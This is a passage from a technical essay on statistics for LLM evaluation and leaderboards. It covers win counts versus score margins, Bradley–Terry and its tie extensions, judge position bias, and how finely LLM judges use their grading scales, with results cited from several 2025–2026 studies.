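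A compromise is to keep the order of the margins but not their exact sizes. Wilcoxon's signed-rank test ranks the margins from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Among 200 prompts, a win by the largest margin counts 200 times as much as a win by the smallest, however extreme the largest is. For normally distributed margins, Vovk and Wang derive an efficiency of 3/π, or about 95%, so the test loses the equivalent of about one observation in 22. For symmetric distributions, its efficiency relative to the t-test never falls below 86.4%. But the judge must order margins correctly across prompts, which is harder than picking the better of two answers.

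### When the judge does not measure the margin

The calculations so far treat the score gaps as measurements. If the judge only adds random, normally distributed error to each gap, margins keep their advantage, because the same error also reverses some of the win-or-lose verdicts. Margins lose their advantage when the judge picks the right winner but is inconsistent about the size of the win.

A judge might always get the sign right but multiply each gap by a random factor unrelated to the answers, for example by grading generously on some prompts and harshly on others. If the models are nearly equal and the true gaps are normally distributed, averaging the gaps still works better than counting signs until the factor's standard deviation exceeds about 76% of its mean. If the factor takes two values equally often, the larger has to be about seven times the smaller before counting signs works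 better. Margins can therefore be worth recording even when the judge's scale is quite uneven.

Some judges use very little of their grading scale. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, examined 480 answers that a small judge, GPT-4.1-nano, had graded between 0 and 1, using grades from the stronger GPT-5 as the reference. The small judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the answers, and its grades had a correlation of only 0.39 with the reference. Sood then examined all 111,400 pairs of answers whose reference grades differed. When the small judge's grades also differed, it favored the answer with the higher reference grade 73.6% of the time. Counting ties as half right lowered this figure to 64.1%, which implies that the judge tied about 40% of the pairs.

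Sood concludes that LLM judges are better at ordering answers than at measuring them, and that a win rate is often the safer target. The evidence for this is limited. Most of those pairs compared answers to different prompts, so differences between the prompts affect the gaps. A cleaner comparison used two answers to the same prompt, but it had only 49 pairs. The judge called 23 of them ties and chose correctly in 22 of the other 26.

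Those 49 pairs also suggest that the sizes of the judge's gaps carried some information. The judge's average gap was 0.54 against a version of the model labelled "unhelpful", where the reference gap was 0.65. Against a clone of the model, both averages were within 0.02 of zero. The judge distinguished a large difference from a negligible one, but it tied 12 of the 14 comparisons with the clone. Its margins would be most useful for measuring how far apart very different models are, and of little use for ordering models that are close.

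## Can the model that wins more often be the worse one?

A model can win most of its comparisons and still be worse on average if its wins are narrow and its losses are large. In the ten-prompt example, A has seven one-point wins and three four-point losses, so B has the higher mean score.

### The same verdicts with different margins

If the sizes of the gaps were swapped, so that A won by four points and lost by one, the verdicts would not change, but A would now be the better model.

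| Case | A's seven wins | A's three losses | Verdicts | Mean score gap (A − B) | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow wins, heavy losses | +1 each | −4 each | 7–3 | −0.5 | B |
| Large wins, narrow losses | +4 each | −1 each | 7–3 | +2.5 | A |

A ranking method that uses only verdicts has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same ranking in both and is wrong in one. Ten thousand prompts in the same proportions would not help. Choosing at random would not help either, because a method that puts A first with probability q is wrong with probability q when B is better and 1 − q when A is better, and at least one of these is 50% or more.

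A has the higher mean only if its win rate times its average winning margin exceeds its loss rate times its average losing margin. If A wins 70% of comparisons, B has the higher mean when A's average losing margin is more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times its average winning margin. With whole-number grades from 1 to 10, a model could win almost 90% of prompts by one point, lose the rest by nine, and still have the lower mean. Near the top of a leaderboard, where a model might win only 52% of comparisons, an average losing margin 9% larger than its average winning margin is enough to give it the lower mean.

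### An impossibility result

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a general version of this argument. They consider a developer who uses preference data to choose the best model from a set of feasible ones. The developer's preferences between models satisfy four standard axioms:

- **Completeness:** the developer can compare any two models.
- **Transitivity:** if the developer likes one model at least as much as another, and that one at least as much as a third, then the developer likes the first at least as much as the third.
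- **Continuity:** if a model ranks between two others, some random mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.
- **Independence:** mixing two models with the same third model, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

Together, these axioms mean that the value of a model π is a sum over prompts x and possible answers y:

U(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the value of that answer, which includes how much the prompt matters. The data record only which of two answers to a prompt is better. The theorem is that no algorithm can use such data, no matter how much there is, to choose the best model for every possible preference and every feasible set.

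The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. One developer cares more about the first prompt, and another cares more about the second. They agree on which answer is better for every prompt, so they produce identical datasets, but they want different models. Any algorithm gives both developers the same model, so one of them doesn't get the model they want. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other wins two of the three prompts with improvements worth 0.2 each.

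The theorem concerns training, but its two-model case is the same problem as ranking two models on a leaderboard. Verdicts are still enough to identify the better model if it is at least as good as the other on every prompt.

The theorem also assumes that each label shows only which answer is better. If people sometimes chose the worse answer, and did so more often when the gap was small, repeated choices could reveal the size of the gap. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that, under a Bradley–Terry model, many noisy comparisons from one person would recover that person's utilities. Whitfill and Slocum reply that preference datasets typically contain one comparison per pair of answers. They also argue that choice frequencies can misrepresent importance. Nearly everyone would choose a correctly spelled answer over the same answer with an obvious spelling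 mistake, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The frequencies would be the same, although the second difference matters far more.

### Putting a price on the difference

To measure preference strength, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to get the better answer in a pair instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. The labellers reported that naming a price took about 6–10% longer than picking a winner. One labeller named a price of 6.34 when the worse answer to a question about data structures was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The price was 0.13 for another pair, in which both answers explained "nuclear family" accurately.

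These prices were hypothetical. When several labellers judged the same small set, they agreed only about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's prices by their standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale.

They then compared direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard training method that learns from wins and losses, with their own variant, which learns from the prices instead. In the most direct test, a labeller judged two models that differed on only three prompts and also said which model was better overall. Over 401 trials, the method using prices favoured a model at least as good as the alternative 90% of the time, against 83% for the method using wins and losses. In the 48 trials (12%) where the methods disagreed, the method using prices favoured such a model 92% of the time and the method using wins and losses 33% of the time. Counting wins was therefore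 usually enough, but it did badly when preference strength changed the result.

Whitfill and Slocum also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the real data with each method. The first four rows below show how often the trained model favoured the answer the labellers preferred.

| Measure | Trained on wins and losses | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All test pairs, weighted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
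| All test pairs, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Using prices barely changed how many pairs the model got right, but the model did better on substance and worse on style, as one would expect if the labellers put higher prices on substance. The Arena-Hard result is weaker evidence because both models lost more than 94% of their comparisons, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance test for the difference between them. Arena-Hard also counts wins, so it cannot show whether the model trained on prices made fewer serious mistakes.

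### Raters with hidden differences

The two-case example involves one judge and several prompts, but the same problem arises when a leaderboard pools votes from people who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity or criterion. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, or average win rate, not mean utility.

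Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while 20% gain ten. Mentioning it raises mean utility by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units but loses 80% of comparisons, so the fitted model ranks it lower.

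The ranking can be wrong even when a majority prefers the option with the higher mean utility in every pair. In the earlier 300-comparison example, A beat B and C by 55–45 each, and B beat C by 95–5. The following 100 raters would produce those results:

| Raters | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 45 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Mean** | **5.5** | **1.4** | **0.5** |

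A has by far the highest mean, but Bradley–Terry still puts B first because B has more wins in total.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the two rankings agree if the hidden differences spread every option's utility around its mean independently and in the same way, and the distribution is not unusual. A model that is usually slightly better but sometimes fails badly does not meet these conditions, because its utilities have a long lower tail that its rivals' utilities lack. When the conditions are not met, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which option has the higher mean utility.

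The Borda result assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot task in which some pairs were compared more often than others. The best Bradley–Terry fit differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions. Collecting more comparisons did not fix the problem, because the distortion came from the fitting objective.

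Gölz and colleagues calculated how much average utility such methods can lose. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter β controls how reliably people choose the option they like more. At β = 5, a person picks the better option 92% of the time when the utility gap is 0.5 and 99% when it is 1, so doubling the gap hardly changes the votes. If each person makes only one comparison at this β, every possible method has a worst case in which the best option has about 2.5 times the average utility of the method's choice. For large β, the worst-case ratio is at least about β/2 for any method and at least about β for Borda, which they consider effectively equivalent to Chatbot Arena's pooled fit. These worst cases do not show how much real leaderboards lose.

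### Skill that differs by category

Pooling causes another problem when models have different strengths. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, point out that even if Bradley–Terry describes each category perfectly, a single rating per model generally cannot reproduce the overall win rates. This is because an average of several logistic curves is not usually a logistic curve.

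For example, suppose half the prompts are about coding and half are about writing. On coding, A is 400 Elo points above B, and B is 400 above C. On writing, all three models are equal. A beats B on 91% of coding prompts and 50% of writing prompts, or 70% overall, and B beats C at the same rate. Ratings that match these two results predict that A will beat C 85% of the time. But A beats C on 99% of coding prompts and 50% of writing prompts, or only about 75% overall.

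Some category differences persist on real leaderboards. Raman and colleagues compared developers' best models in eight Arena categories from March 2024 to September 2026, after adjusting for each developer's overall strength. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the relative advantage or disadvantage had the same sign in every quarter. Cohere's models, for instance, were consistently better at creative writing than their overall strength would suggest. Most of the other differences fluctuated around zero.

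A model's rank may depend more on the language than on the type of task. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. In separate rankings for each language family, each of the top five models overall moved 5 to 14 places on average. Separate rankings by task predicted votes little better than the global ranking did. Some of the movement between languages is probably noise, since the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes.

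Moondra and colleagues also report that about 72% of decisive votes were cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. The same share would cancel if every pair split 64–36, as Bradley–Terry predicts for a 100-point rating gap, so this figure alone is not evidence that different groups want different things.

One response is to estimate more than one rating per model. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026), for example, uses a separate Bradley–Terry score for each combination of model and category. This keeps differences between categories visible, but within each category a one-point win still counts as much as a four-point win.

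### When wins and accuracy agree

Counting wins can also work very well. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested whether an LLM judge's comparisons could recover accuracy rankings on five benchmarks with known answers. Remeli and Hardt removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared two answers without being shown the correct one and chose the one it considered more likely to be right. Remeli and Hardt then fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the verdicts and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

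| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Kendall correlation with accuracy | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 492 | 0.88 | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 126 | 0.82 | 9% |
| GSM8K | 27 | 1,318 | 0.85 | 7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 4,583 | 0.85 | 8% |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 500 | 0.56 | about 20% |

Remeli and Hardt report Spearman correlations above 0.9, although agreement was clearly weaker on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The judge itself answered only 4.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly, yet its comparisons produced a better ranking than asking it to mark each answer as correct or incorrect, which put 38% of pairs in the wrong order. But with o3, a much stronger judge, marking answers separately gave the more accurate SimpleQA ranking.

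The study left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which made the rankings easier to reproduce. The effect seems small, since restoring these models on GSM8K raised the number of models from 27 to 41 but lowered the Kendall correlation only from 0.85 to 0.82.

These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem because every question has the same two possible scores. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer none, the gap on a question can only be 1, 0 or −1. No model can have narrow wins and heavy losses. With ties counted as half a win and a judge that makes no mistakes,

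A's win rate against B = 1/2 + (A's accuracy − B's accuracy) / 2

A model with 80% accuracy therefore has a 55% win rate against one with 70%. In a balanced round robin, ranking models by wins gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The two rankings nearly match in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance advice whose wins and losses come from graded answers, not a judge's preferences. Its Bradley–Terry ranking of 29 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.997 with accuracy.

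Remeli and Hardt's judge had a harder task because it had to pick a winner even when both answers were right or both were wrong, which happened in about 58% of comparisons. Its choices in these cases still contained useful information, whereas random choices would have added noise without favouring any model. A ranking based only on these comparisons had a Kendall correlation of 0.68 with accuracy.

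One reason was "echo", where a model keeps repeating itself after giving its final answer. Less accurate models did this more often, and it made the judge less likely to choose their answers. When Remeli and Hardt added echo to an answer, its chance of winning fell from 65% to 29%. The effect almost disappeared when one answer was correct and the other was wrong.

The study is good evidence that an LLM judge can identify which models are right more often. It cannot show whether counting wins works when some mistakes are much worse than others, because its accuracy scores count all mistakes equally. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether their result extends to open-ended tasks.

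### Can margins be added up at all?

Ranking by mean grades treats a four-point gap on one prompt as equal to four one-point gaps on others. Critics can reply that no common unit exists across prompts or people, so counting wins is more defensible. The ten-prompt example supports this reply. If the judge's scale gave A's three weakest answers a 6 instead of a 4, the order of the grades and every verdict would stay the same, but the mean gap would change from −0.5 to (7 × 1 − 3 × 2) / 10 = +0.1, putting A ahead. A ranking by mean grades therefore depends on the spacing of the scale, which a judge may never have been asked to get right.

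Money gives preferences a common unit but doesn't make them fully comparable between people, because the same sum matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, which removes differences in wealth along with any real differences in how much people care. They avoid part of the problem by treating the goal as one developer's preferences, so the theorem requires comparisons across prompts but not across people.

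Counting wins makes these comparisons too, by treating every win as equally important, so seven small improvements outweigh three serious failures. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes a similar point about training, that every method of learning from preferences implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions. Equal weights are hard to defend when a judge can tell a dangerous medical error from a spelling mistake. They are reasonable when nobody knows how large the gaps between answers are and there is no reason to expect one model's losses to be worse than the other's.

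Equal weights do protect against exaggeration. If raters could report any preference strength, one person could outvote a hundred by claiming a very strong preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, but they note that raters can also have reasons to misreport their preferences under Borda count.

The choice therefore depends on whom the ranking is for. A hospital choosing a model can decide how many small improvements would make up for one dangerous answer. A public leaderboard serves people who would set that number differently, and no one has the authority to set it for all of them.

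A public leaderboard can improve on a pooled win count even without comparing how strongly users prefer one model to another. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In another, the pairwise results are identical, but every user's favourite is a, b or c. Bradley–Terry puts a, b and c in the top three for both populations. That top three includes every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first it consists of the three models that 40% of users like least.

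Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule to prevent this: for any model outside the top k, no more than about 1/k of users should prefer it to all k models in the top group. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three. That is more than one third, so f or a similar model should move into the top three. The rule uses only the order of each user's preferences, but checking it requires several comparisons from the same user. Collecting more pooled votes does not help, because the two populations produce the same pooled verdicts.

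## What does a tie mean, and how should it be counted?

Most leaderboards count a tie as half a win for each model, as if the two answers were equally good. But a pipeline can record a tie for several reasons:

- The two answers are equally good or equally bad.
- One answer is better, but by less than the judge can detect.
- The judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places.
- The judge grades the answers separately, on a scale too coarse to separate them.

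If two answers really are equal, a tie is a correct measurement. A tie on a coarse scale shows only that the gap is smaller than one step. If a tie is recorded because the judge reversed its verdict when the answers swapped positions, it may reflect the judge's position bias more than the answers. Once a leaderboard stores all three kinds of tie as 0.5, its readers can't distinguish them.

### Where ties come from

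Chatbot Arena voters can choose an ordinary tie or a tie that means both answers are bad. Of the arena votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% were ordinary ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Counting both kinds as half-wins gives two bad answers the same score as two good ones.

Whether a judge detects a small gap depends partly on its instructions. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested this with 100 pairs of answers that all reached the correct result. In each pair, one answer omitted or weakened a necessary reasoning step but displayed its sources prominently. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The LLM judges received increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. Under a prompt that put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a tie on 42% of the pairs and DeepSeek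 V4-Flash on 33%, but the annotators agreed with only about five of each judge's ties. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer 2.0% of the time.

The judges could still recognise the difference when Zhao and colleagues had them first strip out the citations and list what each answer supported or omitted, then compare the lists. All three chose the complete answer at least 97% of the time, although the listing step may have done part of the judging, and the procedure cost more than five times as much. On another 100 pairs, where one answer was only slightly more specific, the annotators also judged 96% to be ties, so the judges' frequent ties there were reasonable.

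Verdicts that reverse when the order is swapped can produce ties even when the gap is large. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, gave four small open models pairs of passages retrieved for a search query. Human assessors had graded one passage in each pair as more relevant. The models had to choose a passage twice, once in each order, and conflicting choices counted as a tie. Tie rates ranged from 24% to 45%. Even when one passage had the top grade and the other was irrelevant, the choices conflicted in nearly a third of cases.

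When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. Ties, where its choice reversed with the order, were more common between passages with closer grades, so they carried some information about the gap. But in about three quarters of ties, the model had assigned more than 95% probability to its choice in both orders. These ties came from strong preferences that depended on position.

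Coarse scales create ties that a direct comparison can often break. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave equal grades to both answers in 3,662 pairs where the reference preferred one. When it compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

### Splitting ties or dropping them

The simplest alternative to half-wins is to leave ties out, which can change a ranking. Suppose models A and B have each met model C 100 times, with these results:

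| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate with half-wins | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 75% |
| B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 65% | 67% |

B ranks first if the leaderboard counts ties as half-wins, and A ranks first if it drops them. If A and C tied on 60 prompts because their answers were about equally good, the ties are evidence that A is only slightly better than C, and dropping them exaggerates A's lead. If the judge missed A's advantage on those prompts, counting the ties as half-wins understates the lead.

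*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compared both treatments on human votes, along with a pessimistic rule that counts every tie against one of the two models. Including ties reduced the estimated margins between models that were already close, so dropping ties gave an optimistic view of how easily voters could tell those models apart.

Another option is to pick a winner at random. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) does this when a judge's two verdicts conflict, in a method that chooses the best of several answers to one problem. On a leaderboard, random winners give the same average score as half-wins but add noise. If two equal models tie 40% of the time, the variance of one result is 0.15 with half-wins and 0.25 with random winners, so random winners would require about 67% more comparisons for the same precision.

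### Modelling ties

Statisticians have also extended the Bradley–Terry model to predict ties. The Rao–Kupper model assumes that a judge sees a noisy version of the gap between two competitors and calls a tie when that gap falls below a threshold. With strengths s = e^rating, the probabilities are

P(A wins) = s(A) / (s(A) + θ s(B))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) s(A) s(B) / [(s(A) + θ s(B)) (s(B) + θ s(A))]

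The parameter θ is at least 1, and a larger θ means more ties. Davidson's model instead treats a tie as a third option whose strength depends on the geometric mean of the competitors' strengths:

P(A wins) = s(A) / D

P(tie) = ν√(s(A) s(B)) / D

where D = s(A) + s(B) + ν√(s(A) s(B))

Both tie models reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties are impossible (θ = 1 and ν = 0). The table uses θ = 2 and ν = 1, values at which two equally strong models tie a third of the time. In the unequal case, A is four times as strong as B, a gap of 241 Elo points.

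| Case | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Rao–Kupper | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Equal | Davidson | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Unequal | Rao–Kupper | 66.7% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Unequal | Davidson | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |

Under Davidson's model, A still wins four times for each loss, so a Bradley–Terry fit without ties recovers the 241-point gap. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 71.4% and shrinks the gap to 159 points. Under Rao–Kupper, A wins six times for each loss, so the gap is 311 points if ties are dropped and 218 if they count as half-wins. A researcher who doesn't know how ties arise can't tell which gap is right.

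Davidson's model often leaves the ranking unchanged. At its best fit, each model's predicted wins plus half its predicted ties equal the actual total. In a balanced round robin, it therefore ranks models in the same order as half-wins do, as long as all pairs share one value of ν. In the example with A, B and C, it also agrees with half-wins that B is ahead:

| Treatment | A's lead over C | B's lead over C |
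|---|---|---|
| Half-wins | 70 | 108 |
| Davidson, one ν for both pairs | 112 | 171 |
| Ties dropped | 191 | 120 |

If each pair of models has its own tie parameter ν, that parameter can match any number of ties, so the ratings are the same as if the ties had been dropped. This discards any information the ties contain about how close the two models are.

*Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) discusses the related objection that, for a given win rate, many ties make the estimated gap larger, although one might expect them to be evidence that the competitors are close. A 60% win rate from 60 wins and 40 losses implies a strength ratio of 1.5. If the same rate comes from 30 wins, 60 ties and 10 losses, counting each tie as half a win, Davidson's model fitted to that pair alone gives a ratio of 3.

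Elo's half-point for a tie also implies a model of how often ties occur. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that this is Davidson's model with ν = 2, apart from a change of scale. If p is A's expected score, A wins with probability p², ties with probability 2p(1 − p) and loses with probability (1 − p)². These are A's chances of winning both, one or neither of two independent contests, each won with probability p. Equal competitors therefore tie half the time in this model.

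### Ties from swapped orders

A pipeline that runs each comparison in both orders does hold two contests. In *BayesJudge*, position bias raises the log-odds of a win when an answer comes first and lowers them by the same amount when it comes second. Suppose A's true lead over B is 1 logit, or 174 Elo points, and the judge's two verdicts are independent. The table compares an unbiased judge with one whose bias is 2 logits, enough for the first of two equal answers to win 88% of the time.

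| Judge | Conflicting verdicts | Gap with half-wins | Gap without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 39% | 174 | 347 |
| Biased | 71% | 78 | 347 |

Counting each tie as half a win recovers the gap exactly for the unbiased judge but shrinks it by more than half for the biased one. Dropping the ties doubles the gap for both judges, because each of A's remaining wins required two verdicts in its favour. The odds of the two verdicts multiply, which cancels the bias: e^(1 + 2) × e^(1 − 2) = e². Halving the doubled gap would give the right answer here because the two verdicts are independent, but a real judge's verdicts on the same answers rarely are.

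The effect can be large in practice. In the 2020 test of Yu and colleagues, Qwen-3-8B chose the more relevant passage in both orders 54.4% of the time, gave contradictory verdicts 41.5% of the time and was wrong in both orders 4.0%. If the better and worse passages were two competitors, they would be about 193 Elo points apart with ties counted as half-wins and about 452 apart with ties dropped.

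*BayesJudge* avoids this choice by estimating preference and position bias separately. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes the bias, and half their difference measures it. Judging a pair in only one order leaves the two effects mixed. The method assumes that the bias is the same for every pair, which may not hold across different kinds of material.

### When the prompt causes the tie

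A tie can also depend on the prompt. If two models are asked for the capital of France, both will probably be right, however different their abilities. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that ties in arena votes reflect such prompts more than they reflect equal ability. They used about 160,000 votes from three arena datasets, where 30–40% of comparisons ended in ties. They predicted each result from the models' current ratings, then updated the ratings.

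Skipping rating updates after ties improved accuracy by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the test still included ties. With Bradley–Terry ratings on Search Arena, for example, accuracy rose from 46.28% to 47.29%. Leaving out the same number of random votes did not help, so the improvement did not come from using less data.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the least subjective ones. The gap between the models' ratings had little effect on how often ties occurred, except that ties were 4% to 11% less likely in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps.

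This weak relationship can appear even if ties depend on how close the models are. In Davidson's model with ν = 1, a 100-point rating gap lowers the chance of a tie only from 33.3% to 32.4%. Skipping rating updates after ties improves predictions, which is stronger evidence against those updates, but the improvement is small.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a clearer link between tie rates and how closely matched two models are, using pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% among the closest. The findings may disagree because this analysis counted only ordinary ties, while Tang and colleagues may have included "both bad" votes, which could depend more on a prompt's difficulty. Their higher overall tie rate would fit this explanation.

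A rating model can include both influences. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), a method that predicts a separate leaderboard for each prompt, uses a Rao–Kupper model whose tie parameter also varies with the prompt. Another version treats "both bad" as a separate outcome by adding an imaginary bad model with a rating of zero. The predicted chance of "both bad" rises when both real models have low ratings on a prompt. Unlike ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings, these ratings measure how good the answers are as well as which model is better.

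### Forced choices

Some pipelines avoid ties by making the judge choose a winner, which leaves no way to find out how many pairs were really tied. Suppose A wins 60% of forced choices. A might be better on 60% of prompts and B on 40%. Or A might be better on 20% and B on none, with the judge choosing at random on the 80% that are tied. *BayesJudge* proves that no number of forced choices alone can distinguish such cases. In its simulation, randomly turning ties into wins left the estimated share of ties about 10 percentage points too low after 1,000 comparisons.

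A judge that usually names a winner can also make small differences look decisive. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini two answers to each of 29 tasks. Each judge compared the two answers 50 times, in random order, and graded each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The answers were close by design, with average grades of 9.3 and 9.4. The average gap between the two answers' grades on a task was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

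On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. For each judge, this share exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 tasks, and on one task it reached 56%. A share above 50% is possible only with more than two outcomes, so the judges must have been able to call a tie. The experiment shows how unstable verdicts on close answers can be, but because ties were allowed, it does not isolate the effect of forcing a choice.

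Yagubyan concludes that the judges often picked winners when their grades gave little evidence of a difference. But the grades suggest that some of these differences were real. Grades had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points within a task, so the gap between two averages of 50 grades would have a standard error of about 0.12. If the answers were equal, chance would produce a mean absolute gap of about 0.10, which is smaller than the mean absolute gap for either judge. Yagubyan tested whether one set of answers scored significantly higher overall, and this test could miss gaps that favoured different answers on different tasks.

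Turning off most of the randomness in the judges' output reduced the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

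## Does a finer rating scale let the judge say more?

A judge asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 may use only a few of those grades, like the small judge in Sood's data that gave most answers the same grade. The size of the scale is therefore a poor guide to how finely a judge grades. Ten well-placed levels would keep nearly all the information in normally distributed gaps, but judges often use fewer than ten, even when the scale has 101.

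### Counting the levels a judge uses

Counting the distinct grades a judge gives overstates how finely it grades, because a grade that appears once counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. A better measure is the effective number of levels, which is the number of equally used levels that would give the same entropy. If p(v) is the share of answers that receive grade v, the Shannon entropy in bits is

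H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

and the effective number of levels is 2^H. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a framework for assessing harm in medical answers, uses the same entropy to measure how finely each of its judges grades.

Another version is 1 / Σ p(v)². The sum is the chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same grade, so this version is the inverse of the tie rate. It gives more weight to common grades and is never larger than 2^H.

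Suppose a judge gives 85 to half of all answers, 75 to a quarter, and 65 and 45 to an eighth each. The entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 2 × (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits, or 2^1.75 = 3.4 effective levels. Two random answers tie with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 2/64 = 34%, and the inverse of that probability is 2.9 effective levels. A judge that used the four grades equally often would have 4 effective levels by both measures.

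Neither measure shows whether the grades are any good. A judge that picked numbers at random from 0 to 100 would have 101 effective levels, and a judge grading identical answers should have only one.

### Five formats for the same answers

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, tested how much the format matters when the answers stay the same. They took 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had already graded every answer. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) then assessed all the answers in five formats:

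- **Accept or reject:** the judge decides whether an answer is acceptable.
- **1–5:** the judge grades an answer from very poor to excellent.
- **0–100:** the judge grades an answer from unusable to flawless.
- **Anchored:** the judge compares an answer with one fixed answer to the same prompt, in five steps from "much better" to "much worse".
- **Tournament:** the judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt in the same five steps, and a program averages the results into a score for each answer.

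The ranges below cover the three judges. For effective levels, they also cover both formulas, except in the tournament row, which uses only the tie rate. The last column shows how often the judge's top answer was also GPT-4's top answer, which would happen 36% of the time if the judge chose at random.

| Format | Distinct scores | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for first | Same top answer as GPT-4 |
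|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 5 | 3.3–4.4 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 33–37 | 7.0–12.4 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Anchored | 5 | 2.7–4.3 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 56–66 | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

On the 0–100 scale, the judges' grades were as varied as if they had used 7 to 12 levels equally often. That is only two to three times as many as on the 1–5 scale, although the 0–100 scale offers about twenty times as many levels. The judges strongly preferred round numbers. Multiples of five made up 75% of Nemotron's grades, 96% of Qwen's and 99.6% of DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek gave 70% of all answers one of just four grades (85, 75, 65 or 45).

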